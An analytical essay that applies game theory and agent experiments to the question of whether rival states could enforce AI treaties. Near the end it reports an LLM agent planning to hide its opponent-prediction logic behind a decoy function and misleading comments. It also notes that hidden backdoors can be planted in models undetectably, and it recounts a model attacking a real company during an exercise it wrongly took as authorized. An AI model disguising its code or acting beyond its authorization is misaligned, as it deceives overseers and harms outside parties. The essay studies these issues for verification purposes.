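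| | Perfect monitoring | Noisy public reports | Noisy private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round (last four games) | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds (last four games) | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing a good report | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share who always defected | 31% | 19% | 27% |
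| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Over all rounds, people with noisy public reports cooperated significantly more than people with perfect monitoring. People with private reports cooperated about as much as those with perfect monitoring, which is surprising because in theory private reports make cooperation very hard to sustain. A player who sees a bad report can't tell whether the partner really defected, and the partner doesn't know that the player saw it, so in theory cooperation depends on players randomizing in exactly the right proportions.

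People changed their strategies in response to the noise. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. With private reports, it was to keep a running tally of good and bad reports and defect only while the tally was negative. Lenient strategies, which don't punish a single bad report, make sense when most partners are honest. If a partner cooperates 95 percent of the time and 10 percent of reports are wrong, about two-thirds of the bad reports are false. The estimated increase in leniency from perfect to private monitoring could be due to chance, but people who had cooperated in every round so far were significantly more likely to overlook a bad report when reports were noisy. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduced the damage done by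 noise.

Nearly a third of the people with perfect monitoring seem to have defected all the time, although cooperation was easily an equilibrium. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reviews earlier experiments that fit this result. In those experiments, people learn to defect when cooperation can't be an equilibrium, but only some pairs cooperate when it can.

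Noise can reduce cooperation. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, players saw a number that tended to be higher when their partners cooperated, and cooperation fell as noise made that number less informative. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero also found that noise reduced cooperation, apparently because people misread what their partners had done. The effect seems to depend on the kind of noise and on how easily people can allow for it.

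These results come from people playing for about $20 to $48 each, and AI agents that can read one another's code may behave quite differently. Players could also always retaliate in the next round, however badly a partner behaved, whereas governments worry most about a betrayal that leaves them unable to retaliate.

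## Would threatened punishments be carried out?

A government that can still retaliate may choose not to. The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. Staying may have been sensible, but a rival that expects such patience has less reason to comply.

The folk theorem doesn't rule out the two powers agreeing to cancel a punishment, because it requires only that neither would want to abandon it alone. Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma meets that requirement, since A does best to defect if it expects B to defect forever. But the powers can talk, and if they agreed to forget the breach, each would get 2 per round instead of the 1 that retaliation gives. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, think it plausible that they would do so. If both foresee this, the threat won't deter them, and cooperation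 will fail before anyone has cheated. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes this as a paradox, because talking helps players settle on a good agreement but also lets them cancel the punishments that sustain it.

### A punishment that the victim wants

A complete agreement covers every possible course of events, including breaches. Farrell and Maskin call it weakly renegotiation-proof if no player ever gains by unilaterally departing from it, and if it never puts the players in a situation that both like less than another situation it provides for. Permanent retaliation fails the second condition because both powers prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment.

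A different punishment passes the test. If A breaks the limit, A must keep to the limit in the next round while B is free to exceed it, and then both go back to cooperating. The table compares the total payoffs from each option after A has cheated, counted from the next round onward with a discount factor of 0.9.

| What happens after A's breach | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both forget it and cooperate | 20 | 20 |
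| Both defect forever | 10 | 10 |
| A cooperates for one round while B defects, then both cooperate | 18 | 21 |

A breach gains A 1 today and costs it 2 in the next round, so A won't cheat if 2δ ≥ 1. A also has to go along with its own punishment. It could defect in the penance round and get 1 instead of 0, but it would then have to start the penance again. If V is the value to A of the penance and everything after it, A submits when

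V ≥ 1 + δV, where V = 2δ/(1 − δ)

which again simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. B gets 3 in the penance round instead of 2, so it doesn't want to cancel the punishment, and A can't cancel it without B's consent.

Permanent retaliation required the same minimum patience, so the two powers don't need to be more patient to make their agreement renegotiation-proof. One of the two economists had claimed in notes circulated earlier that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. But van Damme (1986) showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the punishing player can always profit from the punishment, and Farrell and Maskin (1989) accepted the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*.

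In an arms treaty, a state that had exceeded a limit would have to go back under it and stay there for a time while its rival built above it. Few governments would readily accept this. Even in the model, with a discount factor of 0.9, A would submit to at most six rounds of penance. If the treaty required seven, A would do better to defect forever.

A loses 2 from the penance and B gains only 1, so if A can pay B money instead, both would be better off with any payment between 1 and 2. If they split the saving evenly, A pays 1.5, which deters only powers with a discount factor of at least 0.67. A treaty could avoid this by setting the payment at 2 from the start, because B would then gain everything A loses and they couldn't both benefit from renegotiating.

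Profiting from the punishment also gives B a reason to make false accusations, since it gets 3 instead of 2 whenever its rival is convicted. Permanent retaliation doesn't create this motive because it hurts both sides. If the victim profits, it can't also be the judge, but an AI inspector that both sides trusted could judge instead.

### Agreements with no such punishment

Not every agreement has a punishment like this. Farrell and Maskin proved that, apart from borderline cases, an agreement between two patient players can survive renegotiation only if each player has a suitable way to punish the other. The punishment must leave its target worse off than under the agreement, whatever the target does in response, and leave the punisher at least as well off as under the agreement.

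Two firms that agree to share a market often fail this condition. If they compete by undercutting each other's prices, each must receive at least about 32 percent of the joint profit. A firm with less has so little to lose that the other can't hurt it enough without giving up part of its own larger share. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, the minimum is about 11 percent. If they couldn't renegotiate, patient firms could sustain almost any split.

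The extreme case is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player gets 1 for winning and nothing for losing or tying. The two players could take turns winning and average 1/2 each. But neither can punish the other without hurting itself, so the only renegotiation-proof outcome is random play, which gives each an average of 1/3. Evans and Maskin (1989) showed in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that such games are rare. For patient players, almost any small change to the payoffs allows a renegotiation-proof outcome that wastes nothing, though it may not be the one they wanted.

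Many punishments in international politics hurt the states that impose them. Sanctions reduce trade for both sides, and expelling a member leaves a treaty covering fewer states. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can enforce cooperation even when the remaining members would rather not shrink the group, so a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the states that made it.

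Limits on AI may be especially hard to uphold by threatening punishment. A victim that destroyed data centers could lose most of its own economy, as Davidson warned, and one that resumed the race would face the danger that led it to sign. The closest thing to a penance would be for the cheat to stay paused while the victim trained stronger models alone. The victim would want this only if it thought it could train them safely, and the cheat would submit only if the victim's extra lead could not become decisive.

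In a treaty with many members, a few could also make a side deal to leave a breach unpunished. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model agreements that tie future rewards and punishments to past behavior to deter whole groups from breaking away.

Players may also gain less from forgiving a cheater than these models assume. *Reneging and Renegotiation* supposes that players distrust the promises of anyone who has cheated before, which makes a fresh start less attractive. In some games, the players can then sustain much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach allows, but in others the same assumption rules out efficient outcomes however patient the players are.

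### Whether people renegotiate

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, built a game in which the chance to renegotiate should destroy cooperation. Two people each set a price in two periods. In the first period each earns 60 if both choose the high price, but a player who undercuts a high-price partner can earn 114. In the second period each earns 120 if both choose the high price, 90 if both choose the medium one and 30 if both choose the low one. Undercutting therefore gains a player 54. The threat of the low price in the second period is enough to deter it, because the player would lose 90, but the threat of the medium price is not, because the player would lose only 30. The low price hurts both players, though, so if they can talk between periods, they should agree on the high price whatever happened in the first, which leaves nothing to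 deter undercutting.

In the experiment, players who could chat between periods colluded more than any other group, and their collusion never declined. Their financial punishments for cheating were the lightest in any treatment with communication, but victims also used the chat to reproach the cheats "with high frequency and great enthusiasm." Among players who could chat only before the game, credible threats of punishment worked best. Sending one lowered the estimated chance that the sender would cheat by 40 percent, and receiving one lowered the receiver's by 26 percent.

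*An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) tested a related version of the theory. Two partners each chose how much costly effort to put into a joint project and saw only whether it succeeded. They could agree on a non-binding plan. When the researchers added a medium effort level between high and low, the theory predicted that the most effort partners could sustain would fall from high to medium, but people rarely chose medium. The theory was better at predicting how they punished, since forgiving strategies were more common among cooperative players where it called for short punishments.

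In another experiment, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found that many people don't renegotiate even when they have no strategic reason to hold back (*Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*). Most participants made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost.

So people seem less willing to cancel punishments, and more sensitive to blame, than the theory assumes. It is unclear how much of this carries over to governments. An AI negotiator built to get its state the best available deal at every moment might behave more like the theory's players than these people did.

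### Taking away the chance to forgive

Automating punishment could solve this problem, because nobody could then choose to forgive a violation. The Soviet Union apparently built a nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could trigger. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, gives this system as an example of automatic commitment and adds that the Soviet government barely mentioned it to outsiders. Such a system can't deter other countries unless they know about it.

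Economists have long known that a contract with a third party can commit someone if nobody can renegotiate it. The bet that bound Schelling's house buyer, for example, would lose its force if he and the other bettor could agree to cancel it. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) examines what commitment remains possible when such contracts can be renegotiated.

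A newer idea is to permit renegotiation but make it useless. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) studies a standard problem in which a worker's pay depends on results, which motivates effort but exposes the worker to bad luck. Once the work is over, both sides would prefer fixed pay, and a worker who expects that switch has no reason to try hard. The paper's contract has the worker exchange messages that stay private during renegotiation and become verifiable only when the contract takes effect. In the model, this achieves as much as a contract that nobody could change. Rival states would still need something they both trusted to execute such a contract.

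The 2016 theft from The DAO shows what can happen to an automatic rule when its users dislike the result. The DAO was an investment fund run by software on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain). Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17 a hacker exploited a flaw in the code and took about a third of the money the fund had raised, according to the legal site LexBlog. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million and compares the flaw to a cash machine that keeps paying out before it updates the balance.

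The code had allowed every withdrawal, and blockchains are designed so that completed transactions cannot be reversed. The only full remedy was a "hard fork," which would rewrite the record for everyone who adopted it. Fortune (2016) called this "the nuclear option." A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on how much debate it took to reach a consensus. On July 15, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no decision was the right one and that the foundation supporting Ethereum could not make the decision alone.

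On July 20, the fork moved about 12 million ether to a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim their money, and roughly 85 percent of miners, who run the network's computers, went along with it (Buterin 2016, *Hard Fork Completed*). The dissenters kept using the original record under the name Ethereum Classic and defended its immutability in a declaration of independence.

The rule that no one could reverse a transaction therefore lasted 33 days once most of the people running the machines wanted an exception. The founders of an automatic treaty enforcer could override it in the same way if they kept control of the hardware, and after a breach they might all prefer to do so. Reversing the theft was arguably the right decision, since the rule was protecting a thief. But the reversal worked because the stolen money was an entry in a record, which could still be changed after a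 month of debate, whereas an automatic system's destruction of a data center could not be undone.

### The price of a false alarm

If nobody can cancel a punishment, then one triggered by mistake can't be stopped. Suppose two powers both comply, but their monitoring system has a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, and any report triggers irrevocable retaliation. The chance that their agreement survives ten years is 0.99^120, or about 30 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the system would have to average no more than about one false report every 95 years. Leskelä notes that nuclear powers have come close to launching by mistake because of things as mundane as unusual weather.

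With the one-round penance and month-long rounds, the same system would do little damage. The powers could expect about one false alarm in ten years. The accused power would lose 2 and the other would gain 1, and then they would resume cooperating.

Graduated penalties can keep a harsher punishment in reserve. Suppose a first alarm brings only a penance, and the agreement ends only after alarms in two consecutive months. Honest powers would have about a 99 percent chance of keeping the agreement for ten years, while a power that continued to cheat would face the full penalty a month after the first alarm. This assumes errors are independent, which is optimistic, since a faulty sensor may produce the same error repeatedly.

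An appeal period helps too. If a review caught nine out of ten false alarms, the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would rise from 30 to 89 percent. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which participants had unreliable information about one another's behavior and could pay for better information. Most were willing to pay a modest cost, and participants did little punishing without the better information. Those who bought it then punished uncooperative behavior, and the group's results improved significantly.

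Without such checks, punishment can do more harm than good. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012), people contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. When everyone could see exactly who had contributed, harsher punishments raised average payoffs. When the information contained errors, allowing ordinary punishment lowered payoffs even in the long run, and allowing severe punishment left people about as well off as allowing none.

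Reviews take time, however, and an AI agreement may not have much. In Gan's model of a pause, a two-month appeal would use up the response window as a two-month delay in restarting does, and cooperation would end eight months sooner. The parties could prepare to respond during the review if the treaty made clear that preparing was not a breach.

### Would AI systems commit better than people?

Leskelä is less hopeful about AI than proponents of automatic enforcement are. AIs that learn their behavior through training may be as hard to interpret as human brains. Separately trained AIs might even understand each other less well than people understand each other, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate. Early systems could therefore be bad at making credible promises while outperforming humans at almost everything else. Later systems might redesign themselves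 to be easier to check, but an AI could still have set something up in its surroundings before the redesign.

An AI's record of keeping its word would not prove that it would carry out a threatened punishment, because an AI that planned to cheat when the stakes were high enough would also keep its word while they were low. Simple automatic devices are easier to verify than an AI, but they adapt badly to surprises and can't represent a complicated bargain.

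Leskelä also considers an arbitrator that AIs would build together to judge whether promises were sincere. Its job would be narrower than that of the enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides*, because it would not punish anyone. It might still have to be far more capable than the systems it judged. Even with a map of all 302 neurons of a small worm, scientists mostly can't explain how they work together. Running the arbitrator could cost more than the agreements were worth, though the AIs might need it only until they had made their most valuable commitments.

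Better commitment would also strengthen threats. Suppose A binds itself to defect forever unless B accepts the unequal bargain from the previous section, which gives A 2.4 per round and B 1.2. B gives in, because refusing would leave it with 1. B could have made the same threat to A, so both have a reason to hurry. Writers on AI conflict call this a commitment race. The race rewards whoever commits first, even a power that hasn't considered whether its demand is wise. If each issues its ultimatum before learning of the other's, neither can back down and both get 1 in every round.

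If neither power can see the other's choice in time, there is an equilibrium in which each issues the ultimatum with probability two-thirds. They then clash 44 percent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.47 per round, well below the 2 they would each get by cooperating.

Leskelä thinks that AIs may find extortion harder than cooperation, because proving that a commitment is real often takes some help from the other side, and the target of a threat can refuse to look at the proof. Crude automatic devices are the exception, since they are easy to understand and well suited to destruction. Automatic retaliation is one such device, so the technology that would make a treaty's penalties certain might be equally useful for extortion. Leskelä suggests that a jointly built arbitrator could have rules against using it for extortion.

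A power can also defend itself with a commitment that depends on what others commit to. Suppose B binds itself to cooperate as long as A does, and to defect if A issues an ultimatum. If A knows this, it has no reason to issue one, because it would get 1 instead of 2. Two powers that both adopted this rule would cooperate from the start, regardless of who adopted it first, whereas if both issued ultimatums, each would get 1.

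B's rule fails if A has already bound itself to an ultimatum, or if the two disagree about what counts as an ultimatum. For example, rivals who disagree about which of them is growing stronger may each think their own demand is an even split. The rule also fails if A can't tell, before making its own commitment, that B has really adopted it.

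## Do AI agents cooperate when they can read or bind one another?

Computer programs can read each other's code before acting, so each can respond to the other's conditional commitment. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and the programs read each other before choosing the moves. In such a game, a player can adopt the strategy "I will cooperate only if you will," even if the two sides meet only once and nobody can retaliate afterward.

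Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Researchers call the study of such games open-source game theory, after software whose code anyone can read.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If A submits a different program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played once.

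Almost any difference between the two programs breaks this cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding even a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change what the program does, would make the other defect. Two rival governments using such programs would have to agree on every character of the code in advance.

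A looser test, such as whether the other program is similar, might help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two sides coordinate. In ten pairings of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But relying on similarity is risky, because a program can match its rival in every line except the one that makes it defect.

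### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier approach is to check what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues developed this idea at a 2013 workshop in Berkeley and presented it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version with limited computing power. The program in this version searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

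The outcome is much less obvious when two of these programs meet. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B cooperates only if it can prove that A will. This reasoning seems circular, so one would expect both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect. Critch and his coauthors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent gave that answer.

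Both programs cooperate if they can search through sufficiently long proofs. The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, so they know that S is true and that it has a proof.
2. Together, these two facts imply that both programs will cooperate. The programs can therefore prove that they will cooperate.
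3. A program that proves the other will cooperate does so too, because its code says so. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. That is exactly what S says, so steps 1 to 3 have just proved S. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

This result is Löb's theorem. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated it with a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Critch proved a version for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that the pair of programs is a program equilibrium. A player who switched to a defecting program would face defection in return and get 1 instead of 2.

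The same logic can also produce mutual defection. A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, never takes advantage of a cooperator. But when two such programs meet, the prediction that both will defect is self-fulfilling, so each finds a proof of it and defects.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when the demanding program meets the trusting one, a case Critch and colleagues had left open. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs differ only by that swap, so their proof searches succeed or fail together and they always make opposite moves. The demanding program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects,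 while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

Experts can also misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect." They gave readers the "easy" exercise of predicting what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that answer wrong. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true if the program is going to defect anyway. The prediction that the program will defect is therefore self-fulfilling, and it defects against a partner that always cooperates. This program is six lines long and fully readable, whereas governments would have to make such predictions about neural networks, which nobody can yet read like a program.

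### Any bargain, including a bad one

In 2010 the game theorists Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved a "commitment folk theorem." If two players can make their commitments conditional on each other's, they can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each at least the minimum it can guarantee itself. The folk theorem for repeated games is nearly as broad, but it requires patient players who keep meeting, while this one holds even for players who meet once and care nothing about the future.

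This makes conditional commitment look very attractive for treaties, but it shares the earlier theorem's weakness, and more severely. A could write the ultimatum described earlier into its program, leaving B an average of 1.2, and even a completely impatient B should accept. In the repeated game, only a fairly patient B would have accepted it.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If A submits a program that always defects, no program can get B a payoff above 1, so B might as well always defect too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how much the programs can see of each other.

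They also simulated populations drawn from a set of eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. Mutual defection was an equilibrium, but every population ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. This suggests cooperation is easier to reach than the theory alone implies, at least where players can try programs against many others and drop the ones that do badly. Two superpowers negotiating a treaty would have far fewer chances to learn.

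Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use the idea without any code. Each would adopt an internal rule to cooperate once it knew that the other would. Inspectors from each would then examine the other's policies, culture and staff, and both would sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would trigger the two rules but add no penalty for breaking them. Critch and colleagues leave open whether this argument can be made rigorous in the form they want. The practical difficulty is that an institution can change its rules after the inspectors leave.

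### Seeing only part of the other side

That difficulty also matters in theory. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without programs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. A could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. B's program would still cooperate, and A would get 3. B can foresee this, so B has no reason to submit a program that cooperates based on what it observes. A government that could secretly retrain or replace its agents after a treaty inspection would be in A's position.

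When programs are only partly visible to each other, they have to act on incomplete information. In the model, each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. It cooperates if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with meets a minimum, called its caution. Transparency, measured from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes.

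Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. When programs require 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 results in mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs that require only 50 percent confidence need a transparency of 0.14 if the information is about how programs behave, or 0.07 if it is about how their code looks. Programs that require certainty cooperate only at full transparency.

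Moderately cautious programs need to see less than half of what there is to know, which gives some support to the hope that partial inspection will be enough. But these results depend on a known set of eight programs, and a government trying to identify a rival's system can't assume that it belongs to such a small set. A program acting on probabilities can also make mistakes, so it loses the guarantee that nobody can exploit it. The single sharp threshold between defection and full cooperation depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be. If that assumption is false, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but no single threshold separates it from defection.

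### Language models as readers of code

For a long time, reading an opponent's program was hardly practical. In a 2013 open tournament, entrants submitted programs that received one another's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

Language models have made it much more practical for agents to read one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 percent correct after the researchers removed the comments and the programs' revealing names. It still got 84 percent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on programs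 that involve chance.

A model that is right 88 percent of the time would be accurate enough to support cooperation if each power cooperates only when its model classifies the other's program as cooperative. Two powers that follow this rule average 1.88 each. A power that switched to always defecting would be misclassified as cooperative 12 percent of the time and average 1.24, so it would do better to keep following the rule. In this setup, any accuracy above two-thirds is enough.

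This assumes that defectors are no better than anyone else at fooling the reader. If a power could disguise its program well enough to pass as cooperative more than 44 percent of the time, it would do better by defecting. The 239 programs came from a public research library, and nobody had written them to deceive a language model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception in a second experiment. They had the Chinese model Kimi-K2 write programs for ten successive matches, studying its opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents to maximize their score as cooperatively as possible, others just to maximize it, and others to mislead their opponents whenever that helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect colored coins on a grid, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their color.

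The instructions clearly affected the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses and sometimes copied their opponents' logic. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move while hiding that it was doing so. It would include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, give neutral names to the parts that made the prediction, and add comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comments, so a careful reader could have seen the prediction step. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model could plan the disguise and newer models are much better programmers.

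The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that reciprocated the other side's earlier moves. Past behavior may be a good enough substitute for code when rivals meet repeatedly, but in a single decisive encounter they have no such record to use.

The researchers also estimated which kinds of agent would survive if successful ones spread. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers displaced both other kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the initial mix of agents.

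### When the strategy is a written policy

Governments usually know a rival through reports and analysis, and Glass presents a game based on that kind of knowledge. Each player writes its strategy in ordinary language for everyone to read. One player then decides whether to split 60 units with another or keep them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out what the deciding player's strategy requires. Each strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

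Among the first nine strategies, conditional cooperators took the top places. The winner shared with another player if and only if that player would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Claude Opus 4.6 served as judge, and two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively.

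Glass's game favors cooperation more than the prisoner's dilemma does. Glass assumes that each extra unit matters less to someone who already has many, so sharing benefits the recipient about five times as much as it costs the giver, compared with twice as much in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in Glass's game, but Glass argues that authors unsure what others will submit would avoid it, because some conditional strategy never does worse than always taking and sometimes does better.

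When two players each promise to share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with what they wrote. The model used as judge resolved this to mutual sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge, not to the strategies. Rivals who relied on an AI to interpret their conditional promises would therefore need to know how it resolves such cases.

The second- and third-placed strategies were both meant to protect cooperation, but they refused to share with each other. One refused to share with players that were generous to exploiters. The other treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Two powers with different ideas of whom to punish could also fail to cooperate, even if each could read the other's policy perfectly.

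### Contracts, mediators and who enforces them

Players can make promises credible by binding themselves, as well as by letting rivals read their strategies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate in four games: a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here, a price-cutting game, a game about trusting a business partner, and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

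They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini twice because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. Newer models, including the two that Glass used to check the judge, may behave differently.

Without any mechanism, the models nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The researchers then tried four kinds of mechanism:

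- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediators.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player who does so alone.
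- **Contracts.** Players agree to payments that depend on what they do. For example, a lone defector might have to pay the cooperator 2, which would deter defection as an outside enforcer's fine does.

For the last two mechanisms, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one. The table shows how much of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation the models closed. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to models that earned more.

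| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among self-interested players, but universal defection is also an equilibrium under each. The large differences between mechanisms therefore reflect how well the models used them. Extra information about reputations made the models cooperate less. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

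The models were fairly good at designing agreements. Their proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, 94 percent of the time in the common-fund game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. But the gains were not always evenly shared. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent of the gain from universal cooperation, while Claude, which the researchers found was sometimes too nice, earned only 56 percent.

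The near-perfect results in the last column may not carry over to treaties. They come from populations in which weaker models disappear, but a treaty between two governments has to work with the agents those governments use, even if they are weak. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to use a mediator that would have helped it.

For treaties, the biggest limitation is that the experimenters enforced the agreements. Their software moved the points under contracts and stopped a model from taking back a decision it had handed to a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues point out that repetition doesn't rely on such commitment. The 59 percent achieved with repetition is therefore a better guide to what AI agents might do for rival states than the 80 percent for contracts, though even that figure comes from games that no single defection could end.

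The mediator is close to the joint enforcer that some writers want rival powers to build, and the experiment shows that models can design one and will often use it. But the experiment gives no evidence that a government would leave the mediator in charge once it wanted to decide for itself again. Contracts have the same problem, because a state that defects and then refuses to pay the 2 it owes keeps its full payoff of 3. If nobody can make it pay, both sides are back in the original game, where the models achieved 7 percent.

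## Can an AI system's future conduct be guaranteed?

The mediators in that experiment were short rules, but an AI that policed a treaty between great powers would be a neural network. Governments would have to trust it to keep doing what they had agreed.

A program's code sets out what the program does in each case, although even six lines can mislead experts. Training a neural network adjusts its billions of weights until its answers are good enough, but nobody writes down the rules that result. An inspector who has the weights can run the model on any input and see what it does. But if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible messages of just 100 fragments, so inspectors can try almost none of them and must infer how the model would respond to the rest.

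A hostile developer could make that inference fail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant hidden behavior that no feasible inspection would find.

### Three different guarantees

Proposals for AI enforcement often speak of verifying "the AI," but a government could mean three different things by that.

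| What the government wants to know | What could show it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approved model running? | A digital fingerprint of the weights, reported by trusted hardware | The fingerprint works, but rivals have no hardware they both trust |
| Did the model behave well in tests? | Evaluations by its developer and by outsiders | Routine, but models often suspect that they are in a test |
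| Will it behave well in situations nobody tested? | Interpretability (working out how a network's internals produce its behavior) or formal proof | Weak clues, and no proof for any leading model |

Confirming which model is running is the easiest part, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. But the same weights can behave differently depending on what the model is told. In an example Anthropic described in September 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a hacking exercise that was accidentally connected to the internet. The company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model recognized that it was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A government could therefore deceive its treaty-following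 agents into a breach, as in the power-grid example, even if their model passes every fingerprint check.

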